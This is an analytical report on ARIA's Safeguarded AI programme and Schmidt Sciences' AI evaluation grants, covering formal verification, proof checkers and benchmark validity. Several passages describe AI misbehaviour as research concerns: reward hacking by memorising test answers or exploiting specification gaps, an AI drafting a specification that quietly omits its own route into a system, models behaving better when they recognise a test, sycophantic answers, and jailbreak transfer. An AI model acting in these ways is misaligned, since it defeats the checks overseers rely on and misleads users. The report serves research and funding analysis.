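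The programme's areas depend on each other, so ARIA's claim that success in any one of them would make the programme valuable is only partly true. A certified controller needs a specification, and an organisation can't adopt a controller that nobody has trained. ARIA planned to keep the machine-learning work in a secure setting because the work might also help people misuse AI. It cancelled that area when it changed direction in 2025.

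The planned applications were fairly modest. ARIA looked for problems that scientists already understood, that were not too sensitive to starting conditions, and that people already had some way of handling. Candidates included balancing electricity supply and demand, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials. These were reasonable choices for a demonstration. They also avoided the situations where critics thought the approach would fail.

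### Can anyone model the real world well enough?

In the most detailed published objection, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world, so a proof about an AI system in use will at best cover a rough approximation of its surroundings.

The tank example shows how this can go wrong. If a storm washes 1 cubic metre of water a minute into the tank when it is full and nobody is using water, it will overflow even with the pump off. The checker would still accept the certificate, because the algebra is correct for a model that doesn't include storms.

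The specification also has a gap, because a controller that never turns on the pump would meet it and leave the town without water. That gap is easy to fix for a tank, but "harm" and "misinformation" are much harder to specify. Dickson pointed out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when taken out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues accepted that this is a serious difficulty, and that it gets worse with more capable AI. A system that is good at optimising may find the cases where the formal definition differs from the intended meaning.

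Dickson's main example was the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that certain faults in its software would not occur, but they proved nothing about the physical landing. According to an analysis Dickson cited, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk for Mars missions. Roughly half of those missions have failed, so if each failure had a single cause, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

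Dickson thought biology was further out of reach. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested that a gatekeeper could screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Dickson replied that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, over years. In 2022 the leading effort simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues had already given three answers to the general objection. One was that any plan for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. This is a good reply to someone who prefers testing, because testers also assume that future conditions will resemble the ones they sampled. But it doesn't show that people can write a sufficiently accurate model, which a funder has to consider.

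Another answer was that an AI capable of taking control from people would need to plan reliably in the real world, so an accurate enough model of the world must be possible by the time such an AI exists. This argument is weaker than it looks because an attacker needs a model good enough to find one plan that works, while a guarantee has to account for every route to harm. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves thought that making a model more accurate might sometimes make it harder to understand.

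The most practical answer was to include the model's unreliability in the calculation. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ in each step, then a controller proved safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If the tank model goes wrong in one minute out of 10 million, or about once in 19 years, the chance of an error over the 1,440 minutes of a day is about 1.4 in 10,000. That exceeds the limit in ARIA's example, even before counting any risk that the proof itself allows.

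It is also hard to know $\varepsilon$. To be 95% confident from observation alone that it is no more than one in 10 million, engineers would need about 57 years of data with no discrepancy. The proof was supposed to replace this kind of sampling. Engineers may have better grounds for trusting a model, such as well-established physics, which is one reason the approach suits machines like pumps better than systems that depend on human behavior.

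Nora Ammann, who has since become the programme's director, replied to Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She denied that supporters were promising a zero failure rate and argued that a vague model can still be reliable. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on the temperature may be right every time, though it would be useless for predicting the temperature. The tank model treats demand in the same way.

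She applied this idea to viruses. She argued that it would be possible to guarantee that a virus can't infect people without simulating a body, by checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. A rule based on this check would also block some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepted that the check was too hard for the tools of the time, so the example shows how a smaller model might work but doesn't resolve Dickson's doubts about the near term.

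Ammann relied on monitoring to deal with the remaining errors. If the water rises while the pump is off, something is missing from the model, and the system can switch to a more cautious mode. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right. One commenter under Ammann's post disagreed, objecting that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there were really a guarantee. The commenter's objection to the backup controller is stronger, because stopping the pump does nothing about a storm. The tank would also need a drain that works in conditions nobody modelled.

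Dickson also asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Its chips could have a defect or a hidden back door. Ammann suggested cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a particular system, along with hardware that resists tampering. Those would help, but the owner would then have to trust the hardware.

By the end of this exchange, the two sides were closer than they had first appeared. Ammann didn't think the approach was promising for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, or for chatbots, because ordinary language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She thought it suited electricity grids, supply chains and other areas with solid science. Dickson expected formal verification to keep making cars and drones safer, but never to prove that they won't crash. They still disagreed about whether guarantees in narrow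 areas would do much to reduce catastrophic risks. Ammann argued that they would, because secure infrastructure would limit the damage that a hostile AI or person could do.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds also raised the question of cost in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thought modelling biology as proposed was far beyond current science, and that relying on verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Schmidt Sciences has also had doubts about formal verification. These criticisms support at least part of ARIA's claim of neglect, since informed people did think the idea impossible or impractical, but this doesn't show whether they were wrong.

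### The helicopter that hackers couldn't take over

The best precedent for ARIA's bet is DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which tried to build software that attackers could not break into. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher describes how researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter they could all use. Vehicle experts then applied the methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that only Boeing's engineers could work on.

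At the start, a team of professional hackers could take over both aircraft remotely. According to DARPA's *HACMS* case study, researchers then used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They also divided the code on its main computer into sealed compartments, so that an attacker who broke into one could not reach the others. After these changes, the hackers failed to get in.

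The researchers did the same for the helicopter and gave the hackers six weeks to attack it. When the hackers failed again, the researchers let them into one compartment, the camera system, to see whether they could spread from there, and they couldn't. The team repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a flight in Arizona in February 2017, when the helicopter flew its whole course by itself and the safety pilot never touched the controls. As of April 2025, DARPA (2025) said that nobody had successfully hacked the system.

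This is strong evidence that mathematical guarantees can hold up against determined attackers on real machines, without an obvious loss of performance. Six weeks of failed attacks would be weak evidence on their own, for the reasons ARIA gave about red-teaming, but they are more convincing alongside a mathematical argument for why the attacks should fail.

But HACMS mostly avoided the problem that worried Dickson, because its researchers proved things about software, where the rules are exact because people wrote them. They did not prove that the helicopter would avoid a hillside or that its engine would keep running. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that attackers have broken into even formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the chips. HACMS was also a precedent for defending against deliberate attack, which the National Science Foundation had left out of its programme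 a year before ARIA's began.

HACMS also didn't show that the method could verify large systems with a reasonable amount of effort. ARIA wrote in 2026 that the effort of proving software correct had historically "scaled poorly with system size", and it was counting on AI to change that. Dickson and Ammann agreed that AI would help with the proofs. Ammann reported that AI's success rate on one benchmark of formal mathematics had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI systems have improved a lot since. Dickson and Ammann disagreed about whether AI would also help people write the models and specifications. HACMS provides little evidence on this because its researchers didn't have to model much beyond the computer.

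## Why did ARIA cancel its £18 million machine-learning award?

ARIA wanted the machine-learning area of its programme to produce the AI that a gatekeeper needs. It planned to pay one organisation £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to do all the work. Applications closed on 1 October 2025, but ARIA never chose a winner. The main reason was that David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had come to expect that ordinary AI models would soon be able to do much of the work anyway.

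### A single non-profit with tight security

ARIA expected the winner to take one of the most advanced existing AI models and fine-tune it, or train it further, for particular tasks. One version would help experts write mathematical models of systems such as a power grid. Other versions would reason from those mathematical models, check whether a plan was safe, and train controllers.

The competition had two stages. In April 2025 ARIA offered up to five small teams a total of £1 million, and they would have three and a half months to write full proposals. Anyone could then compete for the £18 million, whether or not they had received the earlier money. The winner would have worked from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

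For-profit companies could not host the research, and universities could not host it directly, because ARIA did not expect them to have strong enough governance and security. An AI company could still set up an affiliated British non-profit with a separate board, and ARIA suggested that one might do so to sell its AI to operators of critical infrastructure. The host also needed pledges of at least £3.6 million from other sources. Applicants could write up to 40 pages on how they would run the organisation but only 10 on the research questions.

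ARIA put so much weight on governance because it thought that the results of successful research would carry "substantial misuse risks". An AI that can model a power grid and search for a way to keep it stable could presumably also search for a way to bring it down. So the host would have to work in a secure environment, prevent leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and have a process for deciding what to release. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, which came before the first call, also said that the host should probably keep most patentable inventions as trade secrets. The later calls kept the protection against leaks but let applicants propose their own rules on intellectual property.

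The National Science Foundation's clause had not restricted spillover, whereas ARIA planned to pay for it and then restrict it. That plan fit poorly with Arrow's case for public money, which rests on producing knowledge that everyone can use. With most of the research secret, the public would have benefited mainly through the products built on it.

### Asking applicants what would happen without them

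ARIA required applicants to propose a measure of progress for each of the four research goals and find out how well off-the-shelf tools scored on it. They then had to predict how their work would change the scores over two years, while "accounting for generic AI capabilities improvements".

The question is a test for redundancy. Suppose a team measures how many of 100 power-grid problems its system can solve with a valid proof certificate, and off-the-shelf AI solves 20 of them at the start of 2026.

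| General AI progress | Start of 2026 | End of 2027, off-the-shelf AI | End of 2027, with the project | Rise since the start | Gain from the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 | 30 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Fast | 20 | 75 | 85 | 65 | 10 |

The grant adds 50 solved problems when general progress is slow and only 10 when it is fast. If the £18 million paid for nothing else, each extra problem would cost £360,000 in the slow case and £1.8 million in the fast one. But scores rise slightly more from start to finish in the fast case, so a funder who compared only the first and last scores would think the project had gone better there.

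A capability correlation covers only models that already exist. ARIA asked for a forecast about a particular project, which is closer to what a funder needs to know. The National Science Foundation's reviewers had no comparable figures.

The question had weaknesses as a test. Applicants could answer with a single forecast that combined the two effects. Although ARIA told them to assume no slowdown, they had a reason to predict slow general progress, because a forecast of fast progress would be an argument against their own grant. ARIA also used the answers to the technical questions as evidence that a team could deliver the research, and it had no separate criterion for whether the research would still be needed.

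### The decision to stop

Dalrymple described the decision in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected at the time. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. He treated this as a trend because it had happened with four or five models in a row.

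Close to the application deadline, Dalrymple told Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would probably end up funding nobody. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because he expected many of the capabilities it would develop to arrive soon "by default". The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" It hadn't occurred to Dalrymple that they could stop so late, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

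This was a forecast, and the evidence he cited for it was indirect. METR had measured how well AI does software research and development, which is quite different from building a power grid model that an engineer can audit. But the forecast was reasonable given how ARIA had designed the award. The winner would have spent two years fine-tuning a commercial model while AI companies released better ones, so it would have had to keep starting again with a new model or fall behind.

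ARIA was also right to cancel rather than make the award just because the competition was so far along. It had warned from the start that it might fund no team. Applicants bore some of the burden, since they had written long proposals and sought promises of outside funding.

Dalrymple's argument is stronger on the technology than on the institution. ARIA had wanted powerful tools to be controlled by a non-profit with a duty to the public, and better commercial models do not create one. Getting the same capabilities from AI companies would leave out the governance that took up most of the application.

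ARIA later gave a reason such an institution would matter less. When it redirected the applications area as well, it wrote that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI is AI that people can use for both good and harm. Keeping one organisation's work secret protects little if others can get similar capabilities elsewhere. It may still delay some misuse, so the argument depends on how close openly available models are to what the secret laboratory would have built.

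### Tools for fleets of AI agents

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tooling area. Ammann became the programme's director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser, and published a new thesis in May 2026. ARIA decided to concentrate on making society more resilient to attacks and failures because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The new thesis starts from the premise that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can write software much faster than people can check it. The tooling area is meant to let large numbers of agents produce software and other designs, along with proofs that these meet their specifications.

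Suppose 500 AI agents are working on proofs about one program. In the system ARIA has in mind, agents can be required to supply a proof with each result they add to a shared database, and the checker rejects any result whose proof fails. Other agents can then build on the accepted results without knowing who found them or whether the finder is reliable. ARIA compares its ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most business databases, but the main users of ARIA's system would be AI agents.

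People would spend their time on the specifications and assumptions, since the checker can't check whether those are right. ARIA therefore also funds ways to help people write and audit them, for example by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Another part of the tooling area deals with who should decide how much risk is acceptable. By May 2026 the tooling area was fully funded, and the programme was still due to finish at the end of 2027.

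### Cybersecurity first

ARIA dropped its planned second round of funding for applications to physical systems such as supply chains, but let existing projects finish. In one of them, a team led by the start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

ARIA gave two main reasons for choosing cybersecurity instead: AI is making attacks cheaper, which makes the work urgent, and software is easier to model than the physical world. For example, administrators use a protocol called SSH to log in to servers remotely. An attacker without an account can only send data to the server, and any data, however strange, is a sequence of bits. A specification can therefore cover every possible input, leaving no equivalent of the storm that overflowed the water tank. It could state, for instance, that the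 server gives access only after a valid login.

This partly answers Andrew Dickson's objection that proofs don't apply to the physical world, but only by choosing a problem where the objection is weaker. ARIA's SSH example still assumes that the cryptography and the operating system work correctly. The agency also leaves out attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with suppliers. It estimates that the kind of attacks proofs could prevent account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

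The main obstacle to such proofs has been the labor they require. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. ARIA is counting on AI to reduce that labor.

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for teams to build security software with proofs and for one independent team to attack the results. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks writing and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the builders spend the last week reviewing what happened and choosing the next target.

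| | Machine-learning award, 2025 | Cybersecurity grants, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £18 million for one organisation | £20 million for several teams |
| Who could apply | Non-profits, including ones affiliated with companies | Start-ups, other companies, universities and non-profits |
| Access to results | Secure by default, with the host deciding what to release | Teams own their software but must publish specifications and proofs |
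| Effect of better general models | The grant becomes less necessary | Teams can attempt harder targets |

The last row shows why ARIA was more comfortable with the new grants. It had expected general progress to overtake the work funded by the machine-learning award, but a team that picks a new target every eight weeks can use each better model as it comes out. ARIA also looks for proposals that use AI to do what people could not do alone.

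However, builders did not have to forecast what ordinary AI would achieve without them, which applicants a year earlier had to do. The question still matters because, if agents soon become good enough to verify an SSH server on request, anyone who wants secure servers could ask them to. The grants would then mostly have sped up the work and helped get it adopted, which might be worth the money when attackers are improving too.

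### What ARIA has funded since

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It had planned for three to six building teams and one attacking team. At the planned minimum of about £2.5 million for builders, eight projects would use up roughly the whole £20 million, yet in November ARIA was still inviting more builders to apply. It has probably made some smaller awards or added money. The next applicants were due to hear on 30 November, according to *ARIA*, a notice about the grants from Innovate UK Business Connect.

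The first eight-week cycle was due to end only in late October, so it is too early to say whether the approach works. The theory projects are further along. ARIA selected 22 of them to help define the mathematical languages that the tools will use, and its *Funded projects* marks at least seven as closed. The projects are mainly meant to produce a single definition about as long as a dissertation. Other teams are responsible for turning it into software that agents can use, and under the 2025 timetable they had been due to finish in August or September 2027.

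### Should AI companies train on ARIA's tools?

ARIA always meant to make the tooling area open source, but in 2025 it began to present the tools as training material for the companies that build the most advanced models. Dalrymple said in the ARIA interview that these companies are eager for hard new tasks, and that checking a firewall (software that controls what traffic enters a network) could be one of them. He wanted them to use the tools "to advance formal reasoning capabilities". ARIA was deliberately accepting spillover, though earlier that year it had planned to guard its machine-learning results closely.

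His argument concerns reward hacking, in which a model in training finds a way to score well without doing what its trainers wanted. Suppose a company trains a model to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, and rewards the model when the program passes 100 tests. The model can earn the reward with a program that recognises the 100 test lists and returns stored answers. A proof checker would reject that program, because a proof has to cover every list.

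Dalrymple also expected that models trained on the tools would get better at proofs, which would make the tools more useful when those models came out. If he is right, ARIA's work is less likely to become redundant, because better general models would make it more valuable instead of replacing it.

But a model can still exploit a gap in the specification, like the one for the water tank that allowed the pump never to run. If the specification for sorting requires only that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is valid. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter inviting applications for the cybersecurity grants, Ammann acknowledged that writing good specifications for real systems remains hard.

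The checker can also have bugs. ARIA warned that reinforcement learning gives AI a strong incentive to find loopholes in proof checkers, and it listed a verified checker among the things it would like teams to build. Dalrymple's claim that a checker is "much harder" to cheat seems right, but training AI on it would also put the checker under more pressure than mathematicians ever did.

A stronger objection is that the tools could speed up AI progress. Skill at formal proof may carry over to programming and other reasoning, and ARIA can't control what a company does with a model trained on the tools. Better proof skills could also help attackers, since a failed attempt to prove that software is secure sometimes reveals how to break it. In 2025 ARIA restricted who could hold its own machine-learning results because of the risk of misuse.

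The objection is weaker if companies would do this training anyway. Several already train models on formal proofs, so ARIA's tools may speed them up only a little. But then the tools would also do little to steer companies towards proofs, so the safety benefit would be small too. The best argument that ARIA adds something is that it is building shared tools, which each company would like to have but none would build for its rivals. People who defend hospitals and power grids could also use them, and may benefit more than the companies do.

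ARIA argues that security software with proofs favours defenders, because an attacker needs only one weakness and a proof can rule out a whole class of them. That is a good reason to build the software, but it doesn't by itself show that training more capable models on the tools is safe, because ARIA can't limit companies to teaching those models defensive skills.

### Relying on AI that may not stay steerable

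ARIA wrote in its cybersecurity call that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is true of the proofs, but ARIA also wants AI to help people write the specifications, and no checker can catch a missing requirement. An AI trying to keep a way into a system could propose a specification that omits only that route. A careful reviewer might notice, but the point of using fleets of agents is to produce more than people can review line by line.

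ARIA lists this dependence among its open questions. How much AI can help it depends on how "aligned and reliable" the AI is, and ARIA is still watching whether to assume that the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The original plan relied less on that assumption because it treated the most advanced AI as unsafe to use directly and kept it in a secure box.

Some of ARIA's suggested targets would restore part of that protection. In one, each AI agent can use only the files, tools and network connections it has explicit permission to use, and the designers assume that an attacker may already have taken over the agent. In another, a proof shows that everything an AI system sends out must first pass through a series of safety checks. The proof would not show that the checks are effective, so a harmful message that passed all of them would still get out.

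## Why did Schmidt Sciences choose the science of evaluation?

ARIA turned to mathematical proof because testing reveals too little about how an AI system will behave in untested situations. Schmidt Sciences started from a similar complaint in September 2024 but decided to improve the tests. Its programme, first named AI Safety Science, set out to fund the science of evaluation, meaning research into what tests of AI systems measure and what they predict. This differs from building more tests, which many people were already doing.

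### Benchmarks that wear out

In *SAFE-AI* (2024), the programme's draft research agenda, Schmidt Sciences complained that safety benchmarks rarely had a clear scientific basis and that improving models were quickly surpassing them. Nobody had found a clear way to tell whether a large language model was safe. Schmidt Sciences wanted principled methods for creating benchmarks, and wanted those methods to stay useful as the technology changed.

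A benchmark can become less useful through contamination, when its test questions end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model complies with 100 of a benchmark's 500 requests for help with fraud. The requests leak onto the web, and the next model trains on them and complies with only 25. If researchers then write 500 new requests of the same kind and that model complies with 95, almost all of the apparent improvement came from having seen the test.

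Many of the agenda's other questions were about how widely a result applies. Schmidt Sciences asked whether we can learn anything about the largest models by testing small ones or ones that anyone can download, and whether we can learn anything about a group of AI agents from proofs about one. It also asked how to trust scores when one language model grades another, since a model trained to score well may learn the grader's weaknesses. And it wanted a better basis for the thresholds that developers apply to dangerous capabilities, which it thought they set "only by intuition".

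Schmidt Sciences wanted methods that would last, which is slightly different from avoiding redundant work. It worried that the measuring tools would stop working, whereas redundancy concerns the safety property itself. A technique for spotting contamination could be useful for many generations of models, even if the fraud problem in the example went away by itself. But a durable way to measure a problem that is about to disappear is of little use, and the agenda gave applicants no reason to consider whether the problem would last.

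### Why companies might not pay for it

On its programme page, Schmidt Sciences argues that companies often have weaker incentives to pay for basic safety science than for better products, especially if the benefits are widespread or slow to arrive. It describes the results of this research as a global public good, much as Blomquist and colleagues did. It also thinks academics could contribute far more, since the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models.

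The science of evaluation fits this argument fairly well. A company that works out how to tell a good safety test from a bad one can't easily charge for that knowledge, and its rivals can use it too. The company may also have little incentive to look for a test that makes its own model look worse. But it needs to know whether its models work, so it has some reason to do this research privately.

Schmidt Sciences announced its first grants in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). In the announcement, Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, said that philanthropy, AI companies and governments all underfunded the field. The announcement includes no spending figures to support this.

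The argument is weaker for the applied half of the 2024 agenda. Schmidt Sciences planned to fund tests for inaccuracy, deception, leaks of private information and other weaknesses that were keeping language models out of industries such as education and health care. A company that wants to sell to hospitals has an obvious reason to pay for those tests itself. Hospitals might trust an independent test more, so a grant could still be useful, but successful research would also help companies sell more AI.

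### What the programme left out in 2024

Schmidt Sciences listed five kinds of work it would not fund for now. It excluded red-teaming, by people or by software, because it considered this valuable engineering rather than basic science. It excluded research on ethics, policy and governance because it and other funders would support that separately.

It also excluded new methods for making models safer, including better fine-tuning, machine unlearning (making a model forget something), adversarial training, and editing a model's internal activity while it runs. It expected some of this work to grow out of the research it funded and to matter more in later stages, and it asked applicants to keep in mind how they might fix the problems their tests uncovered. Funding evaluation first makes sense if nobody can yet tell whether a fix has worked.

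Schmidt Sciences gave no reason for excluding research on catastrophic risk. The exclusion covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack capabilities, and AI systems that copy themselves or acquire resources. Perhaps it thought university teams were poorly suited to handling dangerous material, which would fit the narrower rule it adopted later.

Schmidt Sciences ruled out formal verification because it doubted that conventional methods could yet prove any important safety property of the largest language models, and because ARIA planned to fund this direction anyway.

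Schmidt Sciences' scepticism about verifying language models was reasonable, but it is a weak objection to ARIA's plan, which was mostly to prove things about controllers and programs, not language models. A funder could fully share that scepticism and still think a gatekeeper might work.

The division of labour with ARIA is a simple application of additionality. If another funder is about to spend £59 million in an area, an extra million probably changes less there than it would elsewhere. The risk is that the other funder changes its plans, as ARIA did about a year later when it cancelled its £18 million machine-learning award. It has since concentrated on security software.

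Schmidt Sciences made one exception, for certified robustness. A researcher can prove, for example, that an image classifier will give the same answer however an attacker alters the pixels, as long as the total alteration stays below a set size. The proof covers infinitely many altered images, as ARIA's guarantees would, but the property is simple, and the proof doesn't show that the original answer was right.

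### The first 27 projects

In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million in funding for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, supplied computing power, and OpenAI gave access to its models.

The winners included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*; and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and sits on OpenAI's board. Well-known researchers can find money elsewhere more easily than most, so grants to them may be more likely to fund work that would have happened anyway. Their involvement may also attract other academics to the field, which was one of the programme's goals.

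Kolter's project is an example of the basic research the agenda described. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*, he is studying why an attack developed for one model often works on others. Earlier research showed how to get around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Knowing why attacks transfer would help evaluators judge when a weakness in a small, open model is evidence of a similar one in a large, closed model.

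Several other project titles closely match the agenda. One project is about what counts as contamination, another is about detecting it from a model's internal workings, and a third, BenchCraft, is a toolkit for building benchmarks using measurement theory.

But some of the projects seem to fall under the agenda's exclusions. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) describes two at the University of Illinois. Kang is creating benchmarks for how well AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks, although the agenda had ruled out research on cyberattack capabilities. Li is building a virtual environment with red-teaming algorithms that evaluate AI systems automatically, although the agenda had ruled out developing automated red-teaming. Li also wants to find out how much model access evaluators need for different levels of evaluation, and this question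 about the science of testing may be why the project was accepted.

The full title of another project, OpenAgentSafety, includes "Measuring and Mitigating" the harms that AI agents cause, although the agenda had left mitigation for later. Another project covers the formal verification of software, which the exclusion arguably didn't rule out, since Schmidt Sciences' stated doubt was about language models. So the list apparently worked more as guidance than as strict rules on scope.

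### Models that reason before they answer

In spring 2025 the programme moved to a narrower subject, the safety of reasoning models, which AI companies had begun to sell. These models use extra computing power at inference time, when someone uses them, to work through a problem in steps before answering. The steps they write out are called the chain of thought. In *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), Schmidt Sciences offered up to $500,000 for projects of 12 to 18 months. Applicants had 500 words to name the most critical safety challenge or opportunity that these models had created and explain how they would address it.

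So applicants, more than the funder, chose the problems. Schmidt Sciences would judge full proposals on fit, novelty, the team's record and the likelihood that the research would "truly move the needle in AI safety". Novelty was the criterion closest to neglect. But research can be novel in an area where companies already do a lot, and companies were certainly interested in understanding reasoning models in 2025.

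The programme's page lists 20 projects under this heading. At the maximum award size they would total $10 million, but some awards were smaller. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports a $300,000 award for Aylin Caliskan's study of whether language models reason towards a conclusion they already favour, as people often do. *Event Recap* (2026), from TDAI, an institute at Ohio State University, reports $92,364 for Sachin Kumar's work on safety at inference time.

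Two of the projects show why the chain of thought matters for evaluation. If it faithfully records how a model reached its answer, people can read it to catch bad reasoning. Stanford MS&E's *Vasilis Syrgkanis receives Schmidt Sciences Science of Trustworthy AI award* describes a project with Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon to improve these explanations, which don't always reflect how the model got there. A chain of thought can also reveal sensitive information that the model leaves out of its final answer. UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes a team that is trying to remove such information from both.

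The Texas project is a form of machine unlearning, which the 2024 agenda explicitly excluded. The change was deliberate, since the 2025 call invited proposals for both tests and "targeted interventions that actively enhance model safety."

### Three aims for 2026

By 2026 the programme had become the Science of Trustworthy AI. In that year's research agenda, also called *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences compared developing advanced AI to alchemy, because researchers add data and computing power, train for longer and hope that good behaviour emerges.

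The agenda has three aims. The first is to understand and forecast misalignment, or behaviour that people did not intend, especially in models that behave well in training and then fail when conditions change. The second is to develop measurements and interventions that still work in new situations. The third is to find ways to oversee AI systems that are better than people at a task, and to deal with the risks of many AI systems interacting.

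The grants are also much larger. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the other, over one to three years. It said it was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger tier. Applications closed on 17 May 2026. For-profit companies can join a project but can't lead one, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions*.

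Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects through a series of one-year gifts, and each later gift depends on the project's own progress. In principle this would let it stop paying for a project that better models had overtaken, although the condition doesn't cover developments outside the project.

### Construct validity and predictive validity

The 2026 agenda's section on evaluation focuses on construct validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to measure) and predictive validity (whether its results predict behaviour in real use).

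A hypothetical honesty test for chatbots has 200 factual questions and scores each model by the share it answers truthfully. Model P knows little, while Model Q knows a lot but sometimes tells users what they seem to want to hear.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the model knows | 140 | 190 |
| False answers out of ignorance | 60 | 10 |
| False answers despite knowing better | 0 | 20 |
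| Score on the honesty test | 70% | 85% |
| Share of known answers it contradicts | 0% | 10.5% |

Model Q gets the better score, even though only its answers contradict its own knowledge. The test has poor construct validity because it mostly measures knowledge. Its scores would probably also correlate strongly with capability, since more capable models tend to have more knowledge.

A better test would ask each question neutrally several times to find out what the model treats as true, then ask again with a hint about the answer the user would like. It would count only the cases where the model contradicts its neutral answers, and the last row of the table shows that count. Even this test assumes that the neutral answers reflect what the model knows, because nobody can observe that directly. Schmidt Sciences therefore wants researchers to look for evidence inside models as well as in their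 behaviour.

Measuring a test's predictive validity requires data from real use. Suppose companies have released 40 chatbots, and auditors who read real conversations find that 12 of the chatbots regularly mislead customers. The better test flagged 10 of the 40 before release. If 9 of those 10 mislead customers, against 3 of the 30 that passed, the test is very useful to anyone deciding whether to release a chatbot. If the figures are 4 of 10 and 8 of 30, a pass is little reason to trust a chatbot, because 27% of those that passed mislead customers, compared with 40% of those that failed.

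A test can have excellent construct validity and still predict badly. The questions might be short, while real customers talk to the chatbot for an hour and gradually weaken its safeguards. Or the chatbot might recognise a test and behave better, which Schmidt Sciences also wants researchers to study.

The opposite case shows why Schmidt Sciences wants both kinds of validity. When most chatbots are ignorant, the original honesty test may predict quite well which ones will mislead customers, because ignorant chatbots give many wrong answers. As models improve, ignorance becomes rare and most of the remaining falsehoods are like Model Q's. The test then stops predicting just as the problem becomes harder to see. Good construct validity is a reason to expect a test's predictions to hold for the next generation of models.

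Third, Schmidt Sciences would like tests that stay informative when people train models to pass them. If Model Q's developer trains it on the better test, the model might contradict itself on only 2 of the 190 questions but still flatter customers as much as before.

The agenda also covers failures so rare that tests may never reveal them. ARIA cited the same problem as a reason to seek proofs. Schmidt Sciences instead asks whether researchers can estimate how likely such failures are, and how to communicate the uncertainty to decision-makers. This is less ambitious than proof, but it works for chatbots, for which nobody knows how to write the specification a proof would need.

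### From measuring problems to fixing them

A good test makes a model safer only once someone acts on the result. By 2026, Schmidt Sciences had moved far from its original list.

| Kind of work | 2024 agenda | 2026 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| New methods to make models safer | Excluded for the time being | Part of a main aim, though filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and similar safeguards, are excluded |
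| Conventional formal verification | Excluded | Not on the list |
| Red-teaming | Excluded as engineering | Excluded only if it looks for weaknesses without a connection to the science of robustness |
| Catastrophic risk | Excluded | Only certain tests of dangerous capabilities excluded, such as those that need a security clearance |
| Policy and governance | Excluded | Excluded |
| General tests of capability | Not on the list | Excluded without a clear link to safety |
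| Interpretability (how models work internally) | Not on the list | Excluded if it is the project's only focus, because a separate programme funds it |

The agenda doesn't explain why formal verification is no longer on the list. Its absence doesn't make verification a priority, though one listed question is which properties of a strong model a weaker overseer could reliably verify.

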